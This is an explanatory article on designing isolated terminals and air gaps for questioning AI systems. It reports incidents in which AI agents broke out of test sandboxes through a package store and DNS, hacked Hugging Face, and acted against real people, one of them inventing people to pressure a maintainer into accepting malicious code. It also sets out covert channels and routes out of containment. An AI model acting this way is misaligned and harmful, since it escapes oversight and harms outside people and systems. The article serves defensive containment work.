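# Isolated terminals for studying an AI system: how to question it without giving it a route to outside networks

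## What an isolated terminal is and what it must prevent

An isolated terminal is a screen and keyboard linked only to the machine that runs an AI system under study, with no route to any other network. A person can use it to question the system and read the answers while the system can reach nothing else. The arrangement comes from computer security, where operators of military networks, stock exchanges and power plants have long kept some machines off every outside network so that remote intruders cannot log in to them. With an AI system, the main worry is that the system itself will reach outside networks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a restricted test environment had got onto the internet and into another company's systems. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts soon argued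 the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need a fully separate place for testing.

### One room and one cable

In a simple setup, an investigator sits in a small room at a desk with a screen and a keyboard. A single cable runs from this terminal through the wall to the host, the computer or cluster that runs the AI system. The host has no wireless card and no other cable except its power supply, though it also gives off heat. The investigator types a question, the host computes a reply, and the text appears on the screen. At the end of the session, the investigator leaves with some notes and whatever they remember.

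Treating the host as a single machine is a simplification for a large model. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expected an advanced system to need many machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. The isolation boundary must therefore surround the whole cluster. A backup service or management console that the cluster shares with the rest of the building breaches that boundary just as an internet cable would.

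The usual name for such a line is an air gap. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), whose glossary defines security terms for the US government, describes it as an interface between two systems at which "they are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated", so that data crosses only by hand and under human control. The Committee credits this definition to Shirey (2007), *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*. In the room above, the air gap surrounds both the terminal and the host, which are connected to each other by a cable.

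"Air gap" also has a stricter meaning. NIST's *logical perimeter* (NIST is the US standards institute) reproduces a definition in which a system's perimeter includes everyone who receives its output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority", and the air gap is where that review happens. An investigator who reads raw replies is therefore inside the perimeter, unless the laboratory counts the investigator's own reading as the review. A laboratory that disconnects every cable still has no air gap in this sense if nobody checks what leaves the room.

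A sandbox, by contrast, is what NIST's *Sandbox* calls a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software from using any resource it lacks permission to use. A web browser, for example, can run a stranger's code without letting it read the user's files. Because the sandbox is itself software and the machine running it may well have a network connection, a flaw in the sandbox can give the software inside a route to outside networks. Such flaws are common. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical ones discovered within the previous two years.

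An air gap keeps a system off the internet, but it doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from a system that alters them. So an isolated terminal needs a sandbox on the host as well as an air gap.

### Two-way means two parties

"Strictly two-way communication" means that messages pass in both directions between only the investigator and the system, and that neither can reach a third party through the link. Most of the safety comes from excluding third parties. The term is not standard in security.

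Questioning an AI system requires data to flow both ways between the terminal and the host. A single data diode, a hardware link that physically carries data in only one direction, would let the investigator either send questions or read output, depending on which way it points, but not both. Investigators need to base each question on the last reply. After a strange answer, they might rephrase the question, ask for the reasoning, or change one detail and try again. The terminal therefore needs a reply path, which creates the problem of limiting what replies can carry.

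A third party usually gets into the conversation because someone did what was convenient. For example, the investigator also uses the terminal for email, a logging tool forwards transcripts to a server that the whole team uses, or someone pastes a long reply into a second AI system for a summary. In each case the original cable still has only two ends, but the conversation has another participant, which may be able to act on what it receives. Whether communication is strictly two-way therefore depends on everything attached to either end of the link.

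### What has to stay inside

An isolated terminal has four things to keep from getting out, and they differ a good deal in how wide an opening they need.

Acting on outside computers requires the widest kind of access, a live connection on which the system can try something, see the result and try again. Such actions can also harm people directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) refers to agents that went beyond their task and acted against real people during one of the institute's own tests. This is the danger that an air gap handles best, because the system can't log in to an outside computer without a connection.

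An isolated terminal must also keep copies of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from getting out. Anyone with a copy can run the model with no investigator present and only the safeguards they choose to add, and nobody can recall the copy. The files are very large, so they are far more likely to leave on a drive or over a forgotten network connection than through text on a screen.

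Harmful information, such as a workable recipe for a weapon, may fit on a page, and it reaches the investigator through the channel that the setup is meant to provide. Cutting the network does not prevent this, but it helps to control which questions the investigator asks, who reads the replies and what leaves the building afterwards.

Messages to other people or AI systems can be even smaller. A message might be a sentence that the investigator repeats to a colleague, or a pattern that only its recipient would recognize. Babcock and colleagues worried about messages hidden in images or in the host's power use. They also worried about recipients who don't understand what they are doing, since releasing a system may only require plugging something in. Later, in the 2026 case, OpenAI found that agents had unexpectedly begun to exchange messages through a software service they shared.

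A leak too slow to matter for one of these demands can be fast enough to violate another. At one character per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 32,000 years to get out, while a 200-character message would take a little over three minutes. Calling a terminal "isolated" is therefore uninformative unless the laboratory also says what the isolation is supposed to stop.

### Three sources of failure

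The AI system itself may pursue its task by means that nobody intended. In 2017 the usual reason for expecting this was the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that a capable system with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Babcock and colleagues based their threat model on this thesis. They granted that it might be false, but thought it would still give an upper bound on how hard containment could be. The 2026 evidence fits a simpler explanation. OpenAI described its models' actions as an unintended by-product of attempts to solve the test. This is one company's account of its own incident, but it matters for design because it means a laboratory should expect even a system with no interest in its own survival to push against the boundary, and a hard task and a missing file may be enough to make it do so.

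An attacker may also come from outside. Shirey defines an outside attack as one that an unauthorised person starts from beyond the security perimeter, and an inside attack as one in which an entity with permission to use a system uses it in a way that the person who gave permission did not approve. Outside attackers range from pranksters to hostile governments, and Babcock and colleagues point out that a laboratory with a working prototype of an advanced AI is likely to attract espionage. They also consider an employee who deliberately releases a system for ideological reasons, which would be an inside attack. By the same definition, an AI system that misuses its access to the host is also an insider, which is a problem because much of network security is designed to stop outside attacks.

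Human error is also a risk. High stakes put researchers under stress, which leads to mistakes. Equipment that is tiresome to use makes this worse. A researcher who keeps running into a restriction will eventually disable it to get the day's work done, and someone will eventually switch off an alarm that often sounds for no reason. Very few people need to deal with the system directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them with care. But those same people would be exposed to whatever persuasive skill the system has. The system could cause an error itself, for example if its reply made connecting a cable sound sensible to an investigator.

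Keeping the sources separate is useful, even though real incidents will mix them, because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, a better sandbox will not stop a burglar, and a careful guard at the door will not notice that the system has edited its own test log.

### From confinement to containment

Before there were AI systems worth confining, Lampson (1973) described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how to run a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". He had in mind a customer who gives private data to a service that somebody else wrote, and who fears that it will pass the data to the service's owner. If the service works badly, the customer can use the wrong output as evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

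Lampson judged total isolation, under which a confined program may not call on any other program, "quite impractical", because a program on a shared computer can hardly do anything without the operating system, and innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. A service that charges for its work can encode a few bits in the bill. A service that alternates between heavy computation and other activity changes how fast the whole machine runs, and a second program can read the changes as a signal. Lampson sorted the leaks into stored data that an outsider can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are not meant to carry information at all.

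In Lampson's solution, the confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and any program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. The caller decides what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces that decision, slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement would take too many resources, the caller can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

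An isolated terminal gets closer to total isolation than a shared computer could in 1973, because the AI system has the host to itself and no other user's program can time its activity. But Lampson's problem doesn't cover leaks through the caller, since the customer owns the secret and has no reason to spread it. An AI system could persuade an investigator to help it, and the investigator could carry information out when they go home.

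Some writers on advanced AI proposed keeping a powerful system in a "box" and only asking it questions. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist, doubted this would work. In a 1993 essay he imagined being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner, and concluded that over some years the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the idea in role-plays, with one person as the confined AI and another as its keeper, and found the keeper to be a weak point. Roman Yampolskiy proposed narrower channels and a class of "safe questions", and Nick Bostrom suggested tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves dangerously. This work settles little about a present-day terminal, because Vinge's argument assumes an enormous gap in ability and years of contact, and the role-plays were informal.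 But the argument and the role-plays do make a fair case against relying on the keeper's good sense alone.

By 2017, Yampolskiy and two colleagues wanted containment that working researchers would tolerate. Their guidelines treat it as a temporary tool for testing systems that are not yet safe, and sort measures by how much they burden the people who use them. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient. It suits a group that only needs to contain a system until someone notices how capable it has become. Medium containment adds burdens that a responsible team could accept without falling far behind its competitors. Examples are specialised hardware, outside supervisors who practise with drills, and measures to stop the system from accumulating knowledge of its researchers between runs (an application of Lampson's rule about memory).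 Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get round it. One example allows only a handful of yes-or-no questions and shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, and another runs the whole system as an encrypted computation.

A question-and-answer terminal seems to rate about medium on this scale, though Babcock and colleagues do not rate one. Disconnection makes the system less convenient to use but barely slows its computing, and free-text replies are much less restricted than a few shuffled yes-or-no answers.

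The guidelines are out of date in recommending that researchers keep sensitive material from the system, including books on psychology and negotiation and manuals for its own hardware. This advice assumes that researchers control everything the system learns from, but today's large language models have already absorbed a great deal of such material in training. A laboratory can still withhold local details, such as who is on shift, how the room is wired and what the monitors look for.

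The guidelines' more durable advice is to combine dissimilar safeguards, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole system. In the room with one cable, the work divides roughly like this:

| Part of the setup | Failure it must guard against | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the host | The system acts on outside computers, or an intruder gets in from a network | System's unintended means; outside attacker |
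| Sandbox and monitoring on the host | The system alters tests, logs or hardware, and the changes outlast the session | System's unintended means |
| Question-and-answer channel | Replies carry harmful information or a hidden message | System's unintended means; careless questions |
| Power, heat, sound and radio emissions | A signal reaches a receiver without any cable | System's unintended means; outside attacker |
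| Files carried in and out | A tampered file enters, or the weights leave on a drive | Outside attacker; human error |
| Investigator | A person passes on a message or opens a route | Human error, sometimes at the system's prompting |
| Checks on the isolation | A forgotten connection stays in place unnoticed | Human error |

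## Cutting the network: no connection compared with blocked connections

A laboratory can keep an AI system off the internet by leaving out the connection, so that no cable or radio link exists for data to cross, or by keeping a connection and using software to block unwanted traffic. An investigator at the terminal can't tell which method is in use, because the questions and replies look the same. The first method fails only if someone adds a connection, but the second can also fail if the blocking software has a flaw, an engineer gets a rule wrong, or an approved service passes traffic to an unapproved destination.

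### Three layouts and their routes out

The simplest layout puts the terminal and the host in one room, with no outside cable except the power supply. Nothing has to block traffic, because there is no connection to carry it. Most of the remaining routes are devices people bring in, such as a drive, a phone, or a technician's diagnostic laptop. Others come with the equipment. A backup battery that reports its charge to the building's maintenance office has a network connection, even if nobody thinks of it as part of the computer.

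A cluster big enough for a large model won't fit in that room. In the cable layout, the investigator's terminal stays there and a dedicated cable connects it to an isolated cluster elsewhere. The cable may pass through a wiring cupboard where a contractor could plug it into the wrong socket.

In the gateway layout, the terminal connects to a host on a larger network through a gateway, a single monitored machine that all permitted traffic must pass through. This is no longer strictly an isolated terminal, because the host is connected to other machines. The gateway can check everything that passes between the investigator and the host, but it doesn't check traffic between the host and the rest of the network unless the laboratory sends that through a gateway too.

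| Route out | One room | Cable to isolated cluster | Gateway to networked host |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, and drives they carry | Open | Open | Open |
| Power, heat, sound and radio emissions | Open | Open | Open |
| Phones, wireless parts, a technician's laptop | Open if someone brings or leaves one | Same, with more equipment to check | Same |
| Terminal cable | Stays in the room | Someone could tap or misroute it on the way | Ends at the gateway |
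| Remote management, backup, shared storage | Absent unless someone adds it | Open if the rest of the building shares it | Usually present |
| Package store, time server, name lookup, telemetry | Local copies or none | Local copies or none | Usually present |
| Flaw or wrong rule in a gateway or firewall | Not applicable | Not applicable | Open until someone finds it |
| Host's own internet connection | None | None | Present, with software blocking it |

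Isolating the terminal does not contain the system if the host has another connection, because the system runs on the host and the terminal only displays text. Suppose a laboratory removes the terminal's wireless card, seals its sockets and posts a guard at the door, but the host sends a backup to a cloud service every night. If the system can influence the backup, it has a route out that bypasses the terminal. The precautions at the terminal still prevent a different failure, in which a careless investigator forwards a reply.

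When a model can run code as well as answer questions, the boundary may have to cover both the machine that computes the model's replies and the machine that carries out the commands in them, usually inside a sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this arrangement. An outside evaluator often controls only the machine that runs the commands, because the developer keeps the weights. The evaluator then can't cut the connection between the two machines without ending the test.

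### Services that cross the boundary

Many network connections exist for housekeeping, and engineers easily overlook them when they draw a boundary. For instance, a package store keeps internal copies of public software libraries so that individual machines don't have to download them from the internet. This reduces outside traffic, but the store usually downloads a missing library when a machine requests it, so it needs connections to both sides of the boundary. An isolated cluster can instead use a store with a fixed set of libraries that staff choose beforehand and carry in.

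Computer clocks drift, and the logs of two machines are hard to line up when their clocks differ, so machines regularly request the correct time from a server. The requests are tiny, but each one leaves the machine, and a loosely written firewall rule that lets them out may let out other traffic as well. A clock inside the boundary removes the need for the rule.

Remote management is a more serious opening because it is designed to control the machine. Many servers contain a small second computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software from elsewhere, even when the main system is off. This second computer often has its own network socket, so a laboratory could mistakenly unplug the main network cable and leave the management cable, which gives more control, connected. To prevent this, the laboratory can keep both cables unplugged and have staff manage the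 machine in person, or it can build a management network that stays inside the boundary.

Telemetry, the automatic reporting of faults and usage, sends data outward by design. The laboratory needs some of these records and can keep them on a machine inside the boundary. If it sends them out through a data diode, no intruder can enter through it, but the system under study might still influence what the records contain.

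Name lookups need particular scrutiny because they may reach outside servers even when a machine has no web access. Computers use a service called DNS to turn a website's name into a numerical address, and DNS servers pass on lookups they can't answer themselves. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that in September 2026 OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot. In a laboratory with no outside connection, lookups can't reach outside servers. In the gateway layout, staff have to know that the DNS service exists and decide which names it may look up.

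A system can also learn where it is from the services it is permitted to use. AISI ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in an environment that blocked all outside access except through internal proxies, intermediary machines that passed requests to language models. When the researchers prompted the agent to explore its surroundings, it identified the institute, the operator's full name, part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of the team's research. It got some of this from domain names in network settings and security certificates, and engineers wouldn't normally think of a certificate as something to hide. The agent didn't get out, but knowing who is running a test, and on what equipment, would help a system look for a weak point or make a persuasive request.

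### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI's environment relied on blocking connections. Each test ran in its own container, a software enclosure for one workload, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. OpenAI says these controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with prohibited destinations, and to let staff trace network activity to a particular model. Some workloads had no internet access or tools, while others could fetch web pages through a central cache or install software from an internal package store.

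The agents reached the internet mainly through the package store. OpenAI had installed it partly to reduce direct contact with outside servers, but the store could reach those servers, and the agents found flaws in it that neither OpenAI nor the product's developer had known about. In the SANS Institute's short account, the agents moved across OpenAI's research systems until they reached one with an open connection. Either way, the containers had no direct internet access, but the agents used them to reach something that did.

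Once outside, the agents looked for answers to the test, which measured how well they could find and exploit software flaws. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they broke in using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a computing cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Alspach put the total number of compromised services at four. The agents also attacked OpenAI and, according to Green, had administrator rights on one of its research clusters by 19 July.

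An earlier repair to the same package store shows how hard it is to keep a connection blocked. In early July, heavy agent activity made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and brought it back on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents had reached the internet through it again. Staff had seen warning signs as early as May, but even if they had paid more attention to them, the store would still have had to answer requests from a system skilled at finding software flaws. Green adds the more ordinary criticism that OpenAI rebuilt the machine without fixing a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in its operating system.

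The hardening plan narrows or removes outbound access across OpenAI's research clusters. High-risk workloads are allowed no internet access, direct or through another machine, except through a service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks. Their code must run in virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and isolate a program from the real one more than a container does. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach, and adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

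This plan still relies on blocking connections, but it covers the indirect path that a rule against direct internet access had missed. Whether it keeps working depends heavily on the cache and any other remaining services, because a later model can examine each of these programs for flaws. OpenAI seems to accept this, since the new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single machine or service.

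### When the evaluator leaves the network open

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. The agents therefore didn't have to defeat a network block. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they acted against real people or organisations instead. AISI counted 19 such actions.

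Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, or roughly one in five. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

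None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. This doesn't show that the sandbox was strong, because the agents already had internet access, which OpenAI's agents had to break software to get. AISI found that some task instructions were wrong, which led agents to believe that the task had no solution within its proper scope. These errors don't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

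Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, misconfigured some of its test environments. OpenAI says that Irregular meant its tests of OpenAI models to have no internet access, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some environments had it unintentionally. Some models then took offensive action against real systems. Within a few months, agents had reached outside computers by defeating a block, by using a connection that an evaluator had granted on purpose, and by using one that an evaluator didn't know was there. None of this could have happened without a cable to an outside network, but AISI also couldn't have run the test it wanted without one.

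The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October 2026, when it announced that most testing could resume, it had tightened its controls on internet access with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It now blocks egress (any traffic or data leaving the isolated side) at two independent layers. Irregular's case shows why one layer isn't enough. If a single rule keeps agents off the internet, one error gives them access, and the test may run normally without anyone noticing. With two layers, a mistake in one leaves the other in place. AISI's incident report gives a broader reason, that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Under the new policy, staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

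### How often models reach past a weak boundary

Anthropic has measured how often its models reach outside a sandbox that it deliberately weakened, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

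The drop from 39% to about 3% suggests that developers can do a good deal to make models respect a boundary, but it doesn't show that they can do without a strong one. If the scenarios were independent, a model with a 3.1% rate would have about an even chance of going outside the boundary at least once in 22 scenarios, and about a 96% chance in a hundred. These figures aren't forecasts for ordinary sessions, because Anthropic built the tests to offer an opening. They may also be too low, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

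The rate also depends on the task and on the software around the model. The test behind the July incident had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. The boundary matters most when a laboratory is testing the limits of a model's abilities, because it will often remove those instructions and assign tasks that may be impossible.

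### No network links, but still routes

Even a laboratory that has unplugged everything needs to ask what will be plugged in tomorrow. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, argues that people usually decide where to block a system by looking at its connections at one moment, and that this can fail badly if the connections change. The argument needs only a little notation. Draw a boundary around the system and consider the connections that cross it, assuming that they follow a repeating schedule:

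- *A* is the set of crossing connections that are always live.
- *R* is the set of crossing connections that are live at only one step of the schedule.
- *T* is the number of steps before the schedule repeats.
- *w* is the number of consecutive steps that an inspector watches.

|*A*| and |*R*| are the numbers of connections in each set. Most of the time, an inspector sees only |*A*| connections, but closing the boundary permanently means blocking |*A*| + |*R*|. If the inspector starts at a random moment, watches for *w* steps and then blocks every crossing connection that appeared, the chance of having blocked *R* is *w*/*T*, or 1 if *w* is at least *T*.

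For example, a cluster might have no permanent outside connection, but a maintenance contractor might connect a laptop to it for one hour each week. If each step is an hour, *A* is empty, *R* contains one connection and *T* is 168. A spot check at a random hour has a 99.4% chance of finding nothing. An inspector who watches for an eight-hour shift has less than a 5% chance of seeing the laptop. To be sure of seeing it, the inspector would have to watch for a whole week, assuming the contractor keeps to the schedule.

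Someone who knows the schedule can do better by blocking each connection only while it is live. This takes |*A*| + |*R*|/*T* blocks on average. But the timing has to be exact. In Takashita's model, a clock that is one step late leaves the system completely uncontained. If an adversary can choose when to cross after the inspector has stopped watching, observing for less than the full schedule gives no protection.

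In this notation, an air gap is a boundary with an empty *A*. It may still have an *R*, which consists of the occasions when someone carries a drive across. Inspecting the drive at that moment is equivalent to a well-timed block. A boundary with no network links can therefore still have routes across it, which is how removable media have breached air gaps in practice.

The paper simulates a network of 16,384 machines whose connections rotate on a schedule. No live connection crosses between the network's two halves 93% of the time, but a defender who doesn't know the schedule must block 8,192 connections to keep them apart. Takashita designed the network to behave this way. On the real internet, the number of connections visible over two years was at most about twice the number visible in a single snapshot, excluding growth. An isolated laboratory may fall anywhere between these cases, depending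 on how often people make temporary connections. The model also counts connections regardless of capacity, so a drive that could hold the AI system's weights counts the same as a link that could carry only a few words.

Takashita applies the same reasoning to the tools of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs. An inventory taken at the start of a session listed only 30% of the tools, because the agent could load the others later. After every tool whose name suggested a forbidden effect was deleted, the agent could still produce 5 of 10 effects, because it kept a shell, a program that runs almost any typed command. The agent also had six ways to carry something past a reset of its working memory, none of which used the network.

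The proposed remedy is to use a system's wiring and permissions to work out what it could reach, regardless of what it has done so far. In a trading program with 8 deliberately planted holes, this kind of check found all 8, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden strings of text, found 2. The test was small, and the same person built the checker and planted the holes. In a laboratory, the method would also need a complete map of connections, and the most dangerous connection may be missing from the map.

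### Whether testing needs an air gap

Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said in TechCrunch's *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk* that developers of the strongest models should work on an air-gapped network. The security experts whom Alspach interviewed also want these models isolated. An air gap helps because every gateway, cache and package store is software, and these models are good at finding flaws in software. Removing the connection removes the program they would otherwise attack.

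Others want software boundaries that laboratories can observe and test. Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that the security industry is looking for controls beyond the traditional sandbox that don't make agents much less useful, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling for contained systems with "limits we can test". OpenAI's hardening plan takes a similar approach. On this view, several different kinds of controls can give adequate protection, because an agent would have to get past all of them, and each attempt gives staff another chance to notice.

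How much a second layer helps depends largely on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose each layer has an unnoticed hole 1% of the time. If the holes are unrelated, both layers are open together 0.01% of the time. If half of the holes come from mistakes that open both layers, such as an error in a shared settings file, the figure is about 0.5%, or fifty times higher. An agent that keeps searching raises the risk further, because it can get through one layer and then work on the next. At OpenAI, an agent broke out of its sandbox on 9 July and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It then got around those controls through the package store.

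An air gap has its own drawbacks. The laboratory needs a cluster that it can't share with other work, and leaving that hardware idle between tests is expensive. Staff must carry in every software update, so repairs for known flaws arrive late, and each delivery crosses the boundary again. Staff also can't fix faults from home. Some tests, including AISI's, need the internet to serve their purpose, although evaluators can redesign others to run offline.

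Getting the weights is the harder problem for outside evaluators. An air gap around the model must include its weights, and a developer may be reluctant to hand over files that anyone could copy. According to Logan Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Anthropic now asks its evaluators to provide no internet access by default and to permit only the connection to the model itself. This amounts to an allowlist, a list of the only destinations a system may contact, with one entry. The rule is sensible, but it blocks other connections without creating an air gap. For a real air gap, an evaluator could work at a terminal inside the developer's building, but would then have to trust the developer to be truthful about what else the cluster connects to.

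A large language model can answer questions usefully without the internet, and at least some developers will place their models behind an air gap if a customer insists. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection, after about eighteen months of work. Google has since offered its Gemini models on air-gapped equipment that customers can run on their own premises. These deployments are weaker evidence about containment, because they are meant to keep secrets from outsiders while trusted staff use a finished model. A test laboratory, by contrast, may have an unreleased model with its safeguards off and a task that encourages it to look for a way out.

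The case for an air gap is stronger when a terminal only carries questions and answers. The investigator doesn't need the system to browse or install anything, so the laboratory loses little by removing the connection. It also no longer has to trust a gateway to withstand a model that may be better at finding flaws than the gateway's builders. A laboratory that already holds the weights could reserve one isolated cluster for its most capable models and use layered software controls for the rest. Software controls are easier to justify when the test needs outside resources or the evaluator can't get the weights. Even then, *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

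Neither arrangement detects failures. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace. An air gap can make this worse if staff stop monitoring because there is no cable. They would then fail to notice the contractor's weekly laptop for the length of the contract.

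## How questions and answers pass between investigator and system

After a laboratory removes every other connection, the cable between terminal and host still carries whatever the system writes. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives a text terminal as an example of what Lampson called a legitimate channel, which designers build to carry information. Closing this channel would end the study, so the laboratory has to control what passes through it.

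### From the keyboard to the screen

The investigator's typed questions and the system's replies pass through a small gateway on the cable between the terminal and the host. The laboratory runs several controls on the gateway that act on these messages, because the system might alter the controls if they ran on the host. The gateway connects only to the terminal, the host and a recorder that keeps the log, so it adds no route to an outside network. Its program should be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

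The gateway passes only a fixed set of characters, such as the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, counting the space. In questions, this keeps hidden formatting in pasted text from reaching software on the host that might act on it. In replies, it keeps the system from using unusual characters to hide a message. Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's writing systems, has more than 150,000 characters, including some that are invisible and others that look exactly like ordinary letters. A reply that used them could look harmless on the screen but contain a second message for a program that reads the file later. Limiting the characters doesn't stop a system from hiding a message in its choice of words.

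The question then travels to the host over a cable that no other equipment uses. If the cable also carried the building's printer traffic, a third party could read the conversation or add to it.

The gateway cuts off each reply at a maximum length, say 2,000 characters. This limits how much can leave at once and keeps replies short enough for the investigator to read properly, since people skim long answers and may miss a strange paragraph.

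The gateway holds the shortened reply until a set time, such as two minutes after the question, so quick and slow replies arrive after the same delay. Chat services usually show words as the model produces them, and the pauses between words could carry a signal that doesn't appear in any transcript. If the host hasn't finished in time, the gateway shows a standard "no answer" notice and discards the late reply.

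The terminal only draws the characters on the screen. It doesn't turn addresses into links, load pictures, apply formatting or run code. Many ordinary programs do some of these things automatically, which would let a reply affect the terminal before anyone had read it. If a reply took over the display, the investigator might see something different from what the log contains.

Finally, the gateway copies every question and reply to the recorder, which writes them to storage that nobody can overwrite. Without this separate log, a system that could edit files on the host could also change the record of what it had written. The recorder should keep both the host's original reply and the version shown on the screen, because the characters the gateway discarded may be the best evidence of an attempted hidden message.

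None of these steps checks what a reply means. A short, plain reply that arrived on time would pass all of them even if it argued for connecting the host to the internet, and the investigator would have to refuse.

### Data diodes and the Pump

A common kind of data diode is an optical fibre with only a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. No setting or software fault can reverse it, because the parts needed to send data the other way are missing. The link from the gateway to the recorder is a good place for one, because the recorder has to receive everything but should send nothing back that could reveal to the system what the monitors noticed.

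A laboratory could also use two diodes between the terminal and the host, one for questions and one for replies. Although each would be one-way, together they would form a two-way channel. The system could write something, see from the next question how the investigator responded, and adjust. The pair still has some value, because each direction has its own hardware and limits and a program can't open an ordinary network connection across it, but it doesn't restrict the content of the replies.

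One-way links are also unreliable. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, discuss "blind write-up", in which a sender writes into the receiver's memory and gets no response. If the message is damaged or the receiver has crashed, the sender doesn't know to resend it. This hardly matters at a terminal, because an investigator who gets no answer will repeat the question. Nobody is waiting for the messages sent to the log, so the gateway should number them. A gap in the numbers then shows that a message is missing.

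Ordinary networks use acknowledgements, short confirmations that a message has arrived. An acknowledgement is also a signal back to the sender. Kang and Moskowitz, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, considered a less secret computer, "Low", that sends data to a more secret one, "High", which may send back only acknowledgements. If a hostile program on High varies how long it waits before acknowledging each message, an accomplice on Low can read the delays as code. In an AI laboratory, High could be the isolated host and Low a machine that feeds it data.

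Their device, the Pump, is a trusted machine between the two with a buffer, a waiting area for messages. It works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump puts the message in the buffer and acknowledges it to Low.
3. The Pump separately delivers the message to High.
4. High acknowledges it to the Pump, which then deletes its copy.

While the buffer has space, the Pump itself acknowledges Low's messages, and its acknowledgements reveal nothing about High. When the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until High takes one out, so High controls how long Low waits. Two cooperating programs can exploit this weakness by filling the buffer and keeping it full.

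Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much could leak this way. Let τ be the shortest possible delay, and suppose that High signals 0 with a delay of τ and 1 with a delay of 2τ. The number of different messages that fit into a time *k* is *N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − τ) + *N*(*k* − 2τ), because the last symbol took either τ or 2τ. This is the Fibonacci recurrence, which gives a capacity of log₂((1 + √5)/2)/τ, or about 0.69/τ bits per unit of time. Using more delays raises the capacity towards 1/τ but never above it. If τ is a hundredth of a second, a channel meant to carry only confirmations could leak up to 100 bits a second, or about 8.6 million bits a day.

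The Pump reduces this by adding random delays to its acknowledgements, which make the code harder to read. When no hostile program is present, Low's average wait stays the same, so the delays barely affect honest users. Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996) describe early working versions in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) were still reporting difficulties with manufacturing and certification in *The Pump*.

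An isolated terminal doesn't need a Pump for its questions and answers, since replies are supposed to come back anyway. However, the gateway must send any acknowledgements itself, on a fixed schedule, and never forward the host's.

### How much a reply can carry

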